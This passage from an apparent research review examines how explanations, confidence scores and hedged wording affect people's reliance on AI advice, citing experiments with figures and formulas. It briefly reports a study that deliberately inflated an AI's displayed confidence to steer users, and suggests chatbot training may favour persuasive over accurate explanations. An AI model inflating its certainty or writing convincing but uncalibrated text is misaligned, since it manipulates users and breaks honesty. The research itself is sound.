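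This result fits the overload explanation but does not establish it. The fourth experiment used only the two-fact model, and two coefficients are not much to take in. If the amount of information were the problem, people should also have missed the error more often with eight coefficients than with two, but in the earlier experiments the number of facts made little difference to how often they caught it. A visible formula might instead give people a reason to accept a high price, since the apartment does have three bathrooms. The researchers recorded people's answers but not what they looked at or how they reasoned, so the experiments don't show which explanation is right.

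### Doctors, algorithms and the illusion of explanatory depth

The apartment experiments measured what people could do when they could see how a model worked. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) studied how well people feel they understand a decision and whether that feeling affects who they want to make it.

They started from the illusion of explanatory depth, which is the tendency to believe that one understands how something works in more detail than one does. Someone may feel sure that she knows how a can opener works until she has to describe what each part does. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion in 2002, and most later research has concerned mechanical devices and natural phenomena. Researchers ask people to rate their understanding, write an explanation, and then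 rate their understanding again. They measure the illusion by how far the rating falls.

Cadario and colleagues applied this test to skin cancer. They asked people how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancerous lesions. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their understanding at 5.08 for the doctor and 3.99 for the algorithm. After writing down the steps they thought were involved, they lowered these ratings to 4.52 and 3.83. The rating fell by 0.56 for the doctor and 0.16 for the algorithm, so people had overestimated their understanding of the doctor more.

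A dermatologist's judgement is largely hidden from patients, as an algorithm's workings are, but people often complain only that the algorithm is a black box. One proposed reason is that people assume other humans decide much as they would themselves, and do not assume this of machines. *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, a paper on the illusion of understanding in general, suggests other causes of the illusion. Thinking about something abstractly can hide the gaps in one's knowledge, and people may mistake access to knowledge, for example through a phone, for knowing it themselves.

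One weakness of the test is that participants rate their own understanding. A lower second rating shows that they have become less sure of it, but not how much they knew. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. Part of the drop in ratings may therefore reflect a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of particular gaps in what participants know about doctors.

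### What a short explanation changed

In two further experiments, Cadario and colleagues gave some participants a short visual explanation of how the doctor or the algorithm reaches a diagnosis. One diagram showed a user photographing a mole and an algorithm comparing the photograph with moles already identified as benign or cancerous. If the user's mole closely resembled the cancerous ones, the algorithm classified it as high-risk.

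Without an explanation, people felt they understood the doctor better than the algorithm, by 1.10 points in one experiment and 0.70 in the other. With an explanation, the differences shrank to 0.08 and 0.22, neither statistically significant. Willingness to use the algorithm also rose, from 4.61 to 5.31 in the first experiment and from 4.66 to 5.49 in the second, both on seven-point scales, while willingness to use a doctor did not fall.

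In one of the two experiments, people who had seen an explanation still preferred the doctor by 0.58 points, although they felt they understood both about equally well. A lack of felt understanding therefore cannot be the only reason for the reluctance. *For Patients to Trust Medical AI, They Need to Understand It*, an article about this research, mentions other reasons. Consumers believe medical AI ignores what is unique about them and performs worse than a comparable human, and they feel unable to hold it accountable for mistakes. *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI* found a similar pattern for treatment as for diagnosis. Patients felt they understood AI less well than human staff in a service that prepares intravenous drugs, and trusted it less.

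Cadario and colleagues then tested the effect outside the laboratory, with Google search advertisements for a skin-cancer app. One version said the app's algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other explained that it checks how similar they are to cancerous moles in shape, size and colour. Over five days the advertisements appeared 14,013 times and drew 698 clicks. People clicked on the version with the explanation 6.36% of the time and on the other 3.29%.

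A click shows interest in an app, but most people who click on an advertisement are not yet close to acting on a diagnosis. The second version was also more specific, which may have attracted people for reasons unrelated to understanding. Still, an explanation of only a few words nearly doubled the click rate, so the effect on willingness does not seem to be limited to questionnaires.

Such an explanation can reduce under-reliance on an accurate app, but it would make people just as willing to use an inaccurate one. Both compare moles by shape, size and colour, so the same few words would describe either. The diagram does not show which kinds of mole are missing from the library or how often the algorithm misses a cancer.

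Explanations may also increase the illusion itself. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, an experiment with 102 university students, found that explanations from an AI chatbot increased it. Earlier research had found the same for explanations people look up online.

### Wrong scores for job applicants

The apartment experiments measured people's errors but did not ask them to rate their own understanding. Explanations of skin-cancer diagnosis raised people's ratings of their understanding, but that research did not test for errors. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*. In 2022 they asked 218 people, about 40% of whom had experience as recruiters, to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each applicant's CV, saw an algorithm's suitability score between 0 and 100, and gave their own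 rating on the same scale. They could therefore adjust the score by any amount, as many people do at work, rather than only accept or reject it.

The score was accurate for three applicants, judged against ratings by six graduate students in industrial and organisational psychology, and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience, final grade and English skills, had affected each score. The charts for the wrong scores contained the same error. For example, one applicant had an above-average final grade and fluent English, but the chart showed both as lowering the score. The researchers intended this as a clue that something was wrong, which anyone could see by comparing the chart with the CV.

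The charts raised participants' sense of understanding from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale but did not help them find the errors. Participants with charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than those without, so they gave lower ratings to applicants the algorithm had underrated. The charts had little effect when the scores were accurate. The harmful effect was modest, with charts accounting for about 3% of the variation in how far people moved from the wrong scores. It also came from an exploratory analysis, although Hunsicker and colleagues had noted in advance that explanations might persuade people more than inform them.

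Participants noticed at least some of the errors, moving an average of 27 points away from the wrong scores and 15 from the accurate ones. They also found the wrong scores more surprising, and the more surprised they were, the further they moved. Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted that the charts would add to this surprise by making the mismatch with the CV obvious, but the charts didn't. The charts also didn't change how much people said they trusted the algorithm or how competent they thought it was, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the charts' effect.

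### Opposing effects in the car-price experiment

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, investigated why an explanation might both help and harm. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, both before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Participants never learned whether they were right. About half also saw how much each of a few features had contributed to the recommendation. The original model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was wrong half the time.

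On average, people switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times in the twelve tasks, and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times, so the advice lowered their scores by about 0.4 correct answers. This is unsurprising, because the system was right on half of the two-way choices, which is no better than chance.

After the twelve tasks, participants rated how transparent the AI was, how competent it was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues used these ratings in a statistical model of harmful switches. Each path coefficient measures how strongly one quantity is linked to another when the others are held constant.

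| Path from rated transparency to harmful switches | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility assigned to the AI | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who thought the AI equally competent and equally responsible for the outcome, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches. But people who found it more transparent also thought it more competent and more responsible, and both beliefs went with more harmful switches. These two indirect links outweighed the direct one. Matschak and colleagues suggest that people check less carefully when they trust a system's competence or feel that it shares responsibility for the decision. Neither belief predicted switches from wrong answers to right ones.

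The evidence for this account is weaker than the coefficients suggest. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but only measured trust and responsibility, and did so after the decisions. People who had followed the AI several times might have rated it more competent and more responsible to make sense of what they had done. The beneficial direct path also appears only after adjusting for the other two ratings, which overlap heavily with rated transparency. Without that adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful switches.

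The explanations led people to rate the AI as more transparent, but people who saw them did not make detectably more switches of either kind than people who did not. The opposing effects are linked mainly to how transparent people felt the AI was, which varied a good deal even among those who had seen the same screen.

### When understanding is specific

The four projects changed different kinds of understanding, so a good result on one measure is not evidence of a good result on another.

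| What the researchers showed people | Felt understanding | Predicting the output | Spotting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coefficients of a price model | no direct rating | better | worse, unless people estimated first or saw a specific warning |
| How a doctor or algorithm judges moles | higher | not measured | not measured |
| Charts behind applicants' scores | higher | not measured | worse |
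| Features behind car-price advice | higher (rated transparency) | not measured | no detectable change |

Defenders of interpretable models can reply that participants in these experiments never had to show that they understood the implications of the information they received. Even the multiple-choice check in the apartment experiments tested only whether they knew how many facts the model used. A person can know that each bathroom adds $350,000 without realising that the model will overprice a small apartment with three bathrooms. A better test would be to ask participants in which cases the model is likely to fail.

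Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' own understanding of the model passes this test. They could see from the coefficients that it overvalued extra bathrooms, so they designed apartments that it would misprice. They knew how to read a regression and were looking for its flaws, whereas their participants were paid a flat fee to estimate twelve prices. Seeing how a model works may therefore be more useful to someone who audits it than to someone who uses it for one decision after another. An auditor can also check whether a model used in court relies on race, which is a good reason to make it transparent even if transparency doesn't make individual decisions more accurate.

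The red message in the fourth apartment experiment is the best evidence that specific information helps ordinary users. It directed people to the feature of the case they should think about, and they corrected the model more. Peters and Scharlau's general warning to stay cautious barely changed how often their participants accepted advice. The two experiments used different tasks, but the difference in results makes sense, because people can't work out from a general warning which recommendation to doubt.

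However, the message described the apartment and not the model, and people did not need to see the coefficients to benefit from it. This finding supports directing users' attention to relevant facts more than showing them how a model works. The message also appeared only beside apartments that the researchers had designed to be mispriced. A real system would have to detect unusual cases itself, perhaps with a second model, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest. It would sometimes give false alarms, and people might then override good predictions or learn to ignore the message.

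Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own estimate before they see the model, which makes them look at the case first. Answering first may make people less accurate when the model is usually right, as it did in the image-classification experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed.

Specific information is also of little use to people who lack the knowledge to check it. The applicant charts contained a visible contradiction, but to find it, people had to go back to the CV and judge what a grade or qualification was worth. Checking is harder for medical users. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes research in which non-experts tended to trust a language model's diagnostic advice even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to recognise its mistakes.

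## Confidence scores that are accurate, misleading or reversed

A confidence score is a more direct guide to which recommendations to doubt than seeing how the model works. If a model's confidence is 95% for one answer and 55% for another, a user can tell which to doubt more without knowing how the model reached either. But the scores must reflect how likely the model is to be right, and the user needs a better answer of her own when the model's confidence is low.

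### Following the score without deciding better

In an influential early test, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and how many people in ten with each characteristic earned that much. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more. Each time, they made a prediction, received help from a model, chose between their own answer and the model's, and found out which was right.

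Half the participants also saw a confidence score, phrased as the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people. These scores were well calibrated. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, so difficult cases were more common than usual. The model was right on 75% of the selected cases, and participants working alone were right on 65%.

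When the model's confidence was above 80%, people who saw its confidence scores chose its answer much more often than people who didn't. Without the scores, people's choices hardly varied with the model's confidence. The pattern was the same among participants who had to decide whether to hand over a case to the model without seeing its prediction. Another nine participants saw a chart of how each fact had contributed to the prediction instead of a score, and their choices did not follow the model's confidence.

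Yet the scores made no detectable difference to the accuracy of final decisions. Zhang and colleagues explain that the same cases were hard for both people and the model. Participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, including the lowest, so their own answers were poor replacements for its low-confidence ones. At high confidence, their answers seldom differed from the model's, which left few errors to correct.

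Suppose that in 100 high-confidence cases the person and the model disagree on 20, and the model is right in 16 of those. If a confidence score raises the share of disagreements in which she follows the model from 40% to 60%, she follows it in four more cases, for a net gain of two or three correct answers. An experiment with 72 people could easily miss a gain that small. In low-confidence cases, the person and the model are both close to guessing, so it hardly matters whose answer she picks.

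The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by training a second model without marital status, the most important fact, and telling those participants what it lacked. But the second model was almost as accurate as the first, and knowing marital status did not help people improve on it.

### When a score can improve decisions

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, worked out mathematically how much a score could help. They imagine a person who is equally accurate on every case and knows what each score implies about the AI's chance of being right. She follows the AI whenever that chance is at least as high as her own. Her final accuracy is then

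h × [m × Φ(r) + (1 − m) × Φ(r + d)] + m × [1 − Φ(r)]

where h is her accuracy alone and m is the AI's. The AI's discrimination is d, the distance between its average confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance into a probability. The first part of the formula covers the cases in which the score is too low and she keeps her own answer, and the second covers those in which she correctly follows the AI. The point at which she switches depends on

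r = (log-odds of h − log-odds of m) ÷ d − d ÷ 2

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). It is 0 when p is 50%, positive when p is higher and negative when p is lower.

Suppose she is right 65% of the time. An AI that is right 75% of the time but discriminates poorly (d = 0.5, an area under the curve of 0.64) would raise her accuracy to 76%. An AI that is right only 70% of the time but discriminates well (d = 1.5, an area of 0.86) would raise her accuracy to 80%, because she could better tell when to ignore it.

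The advantage disappears if she is only guessing, since she should then always follow the more accurate AI. It also shrinks if she tends to be right on the same cases as the AI, as happened in the income experiment. Li and Steyvers tested the theory with 110 people who judged which colour of dot was most common in an animation. People made better decisions with an AI that discriminated better, and a less accurate AI with better discrimination could produce better results than a more accurate one.

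### Labels on logic puzzles

The confidence scores in the income experiment were trustworthy. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of scores that are not. In the study, 184 adults each received 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw a suggested answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to ten of the puzzles, whereas people in a pilot study had solved only about 26%.

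On eight of the 20 puzzles, the confidence label matched the advice, meaning it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. On seven, it was high for a wrong answer or low for a right one, and on the other five it was medium. Every participant saw all 20 puzzles in the same order. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels and by 2 points on those with mismatched labels.

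| Puzzles | Appropriate reliance | Automation bias | Conservatism bias | Rated usefulness (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching labels | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 2.21 |
| Mismatched labels | 0.25 | 0.46 | 6.29 | 2.09 |
| High confidence | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 2.48 |
| Medium confidence | 0.43 | 0.07 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Low confidence | 0.27 | 0.14 | 5.96 | 1.87 |

Appropriate reliance here is the share of responses that the researchers count as good use of the AI's advice. These responses include correcting an error, resisting wrong advice, becoming more confident when the person and the AI are both right, and becoming less confident when both are wrong.

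The two bias measures are odds ratios. Automation bias compares how often people abandoned a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. Conservatism bias compares how often people with a wrong first answer stayed wrong after right advice with how often they corrected it. A value below 1 means that people usually made the better choice, and a value above 1 the worse one.

Wrong advice with a high-confidence label did some harm, but people who had started with the right answer usually kept it (0.46). The larger failure was that people mostly rejected right advice with a low-confidence label (6.29). Most people probably started with a wrong answer, so they had few right answers to lose and a lot to gain from good advice. Wrong advice with a high-confidence label would probably matter more in a task that people usually get right by themselves.

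Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" for labels that are high for every right answer and low for every wrong one. Such labels show perfect discrimination, whereas even a calibrated system makes some confident errors. No real system could reliably produce these labels without access to the correct answers.

Right advice was slightly less common, as a proportion, among the puzzles with matching labels, so it cannot explain the gain of 20 points. This follows from the usefulness ratings, whose averages for the two groupings agree only if seven puzzles had a high label and eight had a low one (8 × 2.21 + 7 × 2.09 ≈ 7 × 2.48 + 8 × 1.87). The matching and mismatched groups must then have contained the same number of right recommendations, either three or four each, and the mismatched group had one fewer puzzle.

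By the same arithmetic, three or four of the seven high-confidence recommendations were right, and so were three or four of the eight low-confidence ones. Over the whole session, the labels therefore gave almost no information about which recommendations were right. Anyone who follows such labels will do well on the puzzles where the labels are accurate and badly on the others. The difference between 20 points and 2 is good evidence that people followed the labels, but it does not mean that calibrating an ordinary system would raise its users' accuracy by 18 points. The groups also contained different puzzles, which may not have been equally hard.

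People's ratings of the advice followed its confidence label more than its quality. They rated the advice only slightly more useful when the labels matched its quality (2.21 against 2.09), though it had helped them far more. The difference in ratings between advice labelled high-confidence and low-confidence was about five times as large (2.48 against 1.87). Similarly, in an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the AI's certainty affected people's confidence in their own decisions more than the correctness of its advice did.

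### Learning what a score means

The puzzle solvers saw a mix of informative and misleading labels. A real system's confidence scores are more likely to be wrong in a consistent direction, such as always too high, and users might learn to correct for this. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can.

Two hundred people saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, an AI's answer about which colour was most common, and the AI's confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the animation was no help, and people could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant. The AI was right half the time. Each participant completed 50 trials with one of four kinds of confidence score.

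| Kind of score | How to read it | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | probably right above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | probably right above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | probably right above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | probably right below 50% | 42% | 69% |

With experience, people judged the overconfident and underconfident AIs as accurately as the standard one. At first, those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers, but by the end they accepted 19%. The AI with the reversed score was much harder to judge. Of the people who saw it, 44% did not exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

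Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a linear-in-log-odds model. It assumes that people convert the AI's stated confidence, c, into their own estimate of the chance that it is right, v:

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers the estimate regardless of the score, and w is sensitivity to the score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. Someone with a negative w treats high confidence as a sign of error.

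After each trial, the person compares her estimate with the outcome, g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference, g − v, is her prediction error. She then adjusts both quantities:

new b = b + learning rate for b × (g − v)

new w = w + learning rate for w × (g − v) × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

The model allows separate learning rates for b and w, and for trials on which the AI was right or wrong.

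Take a typical beginner with b = 0.6 and w = 0.6, who is using the overconfident AI. It reports 90% confidence, which has log-odds of 2.20. Her estimate in log-odds is 0.6 + 0.6 × 2.20 = 1.92, or 87%. The AI turns out to be wrong, so her prediction error is −0.87. The average learning rates in this group after an AI error were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w:

new b = 0.6 + 0.46 × (−0.87) = 0.20

new w = 0.6 + 0.05 × (−0.87) × 2.20 = 0.50

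One confident mistake has made her more sceptical of all the AI's answers. The next time it reports 90% confidence, she will put its chance of being right at 79%. Her estimate for a score of 50% also falls, from 65% to 55%. She is only slightly less sensitive to differences between scores.

Over 50 trials, average baseline trust in this group fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while sensitivity rose to about 2.8. A person with those values would estimate the AI's chance of being right at about 32% when it stated 60% confidence, and about 99% when it stated 90%. Such a person has learned to distrust the AI's middling scores and rely on its highest ones. The model predicted 75% of people's individual judgements correctly.

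With the reversed score, successful learners ended with a sensitivity of −2.15, so they had reversed their first assumption. The others ended close to zero, which means they had come to ignore the score. After an AI error, the successful learners adjusted their sensitivity about 30 times as fast as the others.

The task was favourable to learning because the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped so little that someone who knew how to read them could have reached 97% accuracy. Real scores are seldom this clear. Participants also had no answer of their own to defend. In practice, people may give more weight to the accuracy they have observed in an AI than to its stated confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which stated confidence influenced people's beliefs about whether an answer was correct, but observed accuracy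 had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. In the question-answering experiment of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

Bad confidence scores can harm people's decisions even when they get feedback. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 135 people classified 192 blurred images with help from one of three image classifiers, and were shown the right answer each time. Displaying the best classifier's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%. Displaying the confidence of the worst classifier, which was less accurate than people and had the largest calibration error, lowered the odds by 23% and made people switch answers more often. The experiment can't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of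 poor accuracy. The confidence display also shaded several possible answers instead of highlighting one, so people may have responded to the alternatives as well as to the confidence.

### Without feedback, and after disclosure

Many users never learn whether a recommendation was right, or learn too late to connect the result with the score. In the learning model, someone who doesn't know the outcome cannot calculate a prediction error, so b and w keep their starting values. A beginner with the values used above would continue to treat a 90% score as an 87% chance of being right, however often the AI was wrong. People who can form their own opinion of each case can also notice when a confident AI disagrees with them, but this is weak evidence if their own answers are often wrong.

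*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 126 participants each. Participants identified photographs as New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then with an AI's answer and percentage confidence. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The researchers called the 70% version well calibrated because its average confidence equalled its accuracy. This is a looser test than checking that confidence matches accuracy at every confidence level.

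In the first experiment, participants judged ten photographs without feedback and then said whether they thought the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one answered correctly. Most thought its confidence was about right. Reported trust in the AI did not differ noticeably between the three groups, but in the next 30 tasks, people with the overconfident AI adopted more of its wrong answers and people with the underconfident AI rejected more of its right ones.

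In the second experiment, the researchers told participants at the start which kind of AI they had. After each of the first ten photographs, they told participants whether their answer was right, and then gave them the AI's overall accuracy. As before, participants got no feedback in the 30 tasks that followed. This time, 76% of those with the underconfident AI and 74% of those with the overconfident AI identified it correctly.

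| AI's average confidence | Adoption of its advice | Trust in its predictions (1 to 7) | Gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, not told | 40% | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 60%, told | 45% | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| 70%, not told | 57% | 5.2 | 11.9 |
| 70%, told | 59% | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| 80%, not told | 70% | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| 80%, told | 46% | 4.4 | 8.0 |

Although most people now recognised the problem, their decisions did not improve significantly. Those who learned that the AI was overconfident adopted fewer of its wrong answers but also fewer of its right ones, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. Those who learned that it was underconfident had reason to rely on it more, but they trusted its predictions less than people who had not been told, and adopted its advice about as often.

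The wording of the disclosure may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that shows 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, whereas the real gap was 10. Someone who took 20 points off the AI's average score of 80% would get 60%. People were right 65% of the time without help, so she would have good reason to prefer her own answer. The wording cannot explain the response to the underconfident AI, because adding 20 points to its score should have made people follow it more. Li and colleagues suggest that people generalise from one fault to another, so an AI with inaccurate confidence scores also seems worse at the task.

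The experiment combined the disclosure with feedback, so their separate effects are unknown. A person who knows only that a score is too high must still guess how far to lower it, and ten photographs may also have been too few to learn from. The participants in *Learning to Trust* had 50 trials, much clearer scores and feedback to the end, and they learned to convert the scores into something useful.

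### Overstating confidence on purpose

If people undervalue good advice, a system might help them by claiming more confidence than it has. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this on four tasks, such as dating paintings and detecting sarcasm. They told participants, correctly, that the advice was about 80% accurate. Depending on the task, participants were right 64% to 73% of the time before the advice and 74% to 77% afterwards, so they would have done better by always following it. According to Stanford HAI's article about the research, *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, people tended to ignore advice with only 60% to 70% confidence.

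The researchers trained a model on these responses to predict when people would change their answers and by how much. They then used the model to find a better way to display the AI's confidence, by multiplying its log-odds by one number and adding another. If the display adds 1 to the log-odds, for example, 60% confidence appears as 80%. The recommendations and their ranking by confidence stay the same, so only calibration changes. In tests on all four tasks, new participants performed better with the exaggerated confidence than with the accurate version.

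This seems to contradict the city-photograph experiments, in which an overconfident AI reduced the benefit of advice. The results probably differ because of how much people could improve on the AI's answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants remained less accurate than their adviser, so pushing them towards its answers helped. In the first city experiment, people with the well-calibrated AI improved by about 12 points from an average of 65%, which puts them at roughly 77%, above the AI's 70%. People were already correcting some of the AI's errors, and exaggerated confidence led them to accept more.

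Vodrahalli and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for practical use and acknowledge that it can mislead people. Its effect would also be hard to sustain. Users who received feedback could learn to discount the inflated scores, as the participants in *Learning to Trust* did. If users were told about the inflation instead, the city experiments suggest that they might begin to reject good advice along with bad.

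## How people judge a chatbot's certainty from its wording

Chatbots rarely display a confidence score, so users usually have to judge whether an answer is right from a few sentences of fluent text. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "certainly" may influence that judgement, as may the length of the answer. The wording is a good guide only if it reflects how likely the answer is to be right and readers interpret it correctly.

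### Three kinds of confidence

A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next piece of text. When it answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities it assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and rescale them so they add up to one. If C has the highest probability, at 0.45, the model answers C with an internal confidence of 45%. For an open question, researchers can ask the model whether its own answer is true and read the probability it assigns to "true". They can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

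Verbalised confidence is the certainty that a chatbot's words express, as in "It is definitely C" or "It may be C". The reader then forms a belief about how likely the answer is to be right. This belief, the verbalised confidence and the model's internal confidence can all differ. For example, a model with an internal confidence of 45% may write "The answer is C", add a tidy paragraph of reasons, and leave the reader 90% sure.

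### What readers miss in an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers, in experiments with 301 people in the United States. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions; newer models have since replaced all three. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers drew questions from every level of internal confidence, so hard ones were more common than usual and the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them.

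The researchers defined the calibration gap as the difference in calibration error between the readers' estimates and the model's internal confidence, and the discrimination gap as the corresponding difference in the area under the curve. In the table, "default" means the explanation the model gave when simply asked for one, and "matched" means wording that fits the model's internal confidence.

| Measure | Model | Internal confidence | Readers, default | Readers, matched |
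|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error | PaLM2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Calibration error | GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Area under the curve | GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Area under the curve | PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Area under the curve | GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With default explanations, readers could tell right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than by guessing. The calibration gap was large for the exam questions, where readers overestimated the models' accuracy, but small for the trivia questions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about an exam topic were not detectably better at judging the answers.

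Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why the explanations revealed so little. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of answers, and people prefer long, detailed explanations, so training may favour convincing text. Also, once a model has given an answer, the most natural continuation is text that supports it. The experiment may have strengthened this effect, because the researchers gave each model its own answer and asked it to explain that answer, which in effect meant defending it rather than assessing it.

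### Length and matched wording

Of the 301 participants, 179 saw altered explanations. The researchers prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. A third version gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, in about nine words.

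Readers' confidence rose with the certainty of the wording and with the length of the explanation. But longer explanations did not help them judge which answers were right. The area under the curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word version, with no detectable difference.

In these experiments, each question appeared with all three levels of certainty, so the wording was unrelated to the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of matching them, the researchers kept only the responses whose wording fit the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" explanations if internal confidence was at most 65%, "sure" explanations if it was above 75%, and "somewhat sure" explanations if it was in between. Both gaps were narrower among these responses. For the trivia questions, readers' estimates were better calibrated than the model's internal confidence.

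This was a simulation, and no participant had a session in which the wording always followed the model's confidence. The researchers also chose the thresholds that worked best on the same responses, which inflated the result. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the area under the curve was 0.65 and the calibration error was 0.20, so most of the improvement remained. Some of it may have come from the content of the explanations rather than the hedges, because the model also gave reasons for doubt when prompted to be unsure. In one case, it wrote that it was not sure of its answer and then named a different answer as correct.

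Matched wording helped people judge the model's answers but did not make their own answers more accurate. In the exam-question experiments, participants gave their own answer after reading the model's. With GPT-3.5, participants were right 51% of the time and the model 52%. With PaLM2, participants were right 45% of the time and the model 47%. Participants chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

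Picking at random from the three remaining options would have been right about 20% of the time, so participants knew something about the subject, but less than the model did. Matched wording could help them see which answers to doubt, but as in Zhang and colleagues' income experiment, they seldom had a better answer. Such warnings are more useful to people who can look up the correct answer.

### Hedges when people can search

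Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 online workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real responses by Microsoft's Copilot, and a fourth group had no AI. The AI was right on four of the eight questions.

One group saw the answers without hedges. Another group saw half of them with first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and a third group saw impersonal hedges instead, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was right.

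| Outcome | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agrees with the AI's | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Accuracy of final answers | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |

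When the AI used first-person hedges, people agreed with it significantly less than when it used no hedges. They were also significantly less confident in its answers and less willing to use it, and their own answers were significantly more accurate. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. Neither kind of hedge changed how trustworthy people rated the AI, so this questionnaire measure of trust did not detect a clear change in reliance.

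The table also allows a rough estimate of where the extra accuracy came from. Let R be the share of the AI's right answers that people accepted and W the share of its wrong answers that they accepted. Because half the AI's answers were right and every question had only two possible answers,

agreement = (R + W) ÷ 2

accuracy = (R + 1 − W) ÷ 2

Solving these gives R = 95% and W = 67% without hedges, and R = 98% and W = 52% with first-person hedges, so people accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. The figures are approximate because the percentages are estimates from a statistical model, but Kim and colleagues also attribute the gain to less over-reliance, based on an exploratory analysis.

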